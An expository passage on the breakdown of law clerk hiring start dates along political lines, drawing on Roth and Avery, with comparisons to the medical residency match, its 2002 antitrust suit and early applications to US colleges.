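The market has since divided along political lines. In *Unraveling in law clerk recruitment, along political lines* (2026), Alvin Roth, one of Avery's co-authors, quotes a Harvard Crimson report that judges aligned with the conservative legal movement increasingly recruit Harvard students in their first year. Most judges still follow the plan. Above the Law's *Conservative Judges Hiring Clerks Before 1L Exams* (2026), a highly critical commentary, reports one student's understanding that some classmates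 had arranged clerkships in their first autumn, before taking any exams.

Avery and colleagues had suggested in 2007 that such a division might let a start date survive in part of the market. They speculated that conservative judges had more reason to hire early because most students at elite law schools were liberal, which left fewer strong candidates who shared the judges' views. A judge who chooses clerks partly for their legal philosophy also loses less by hiring before grades are available. Employers who benefit from waiting can therefore keep to a rule that other employers break.

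The medical match had advantages that judges lacked, including schools that could withhold information and an organisation that could enforce agreements. It also needed political protection. Residents sued in 2002, claiming that the match held down their pay, and a court dismissed the case in 2004 after Congress passed a law shielding the match from such claims.

Some start dates hold even without a match. Avery and colleagues note that selective US colleges compete hard for early applicants but rarely ask for applications before the last year of school. The published cases may exaggerate how often restrictions break down, as they may for penalties on simulated agents.
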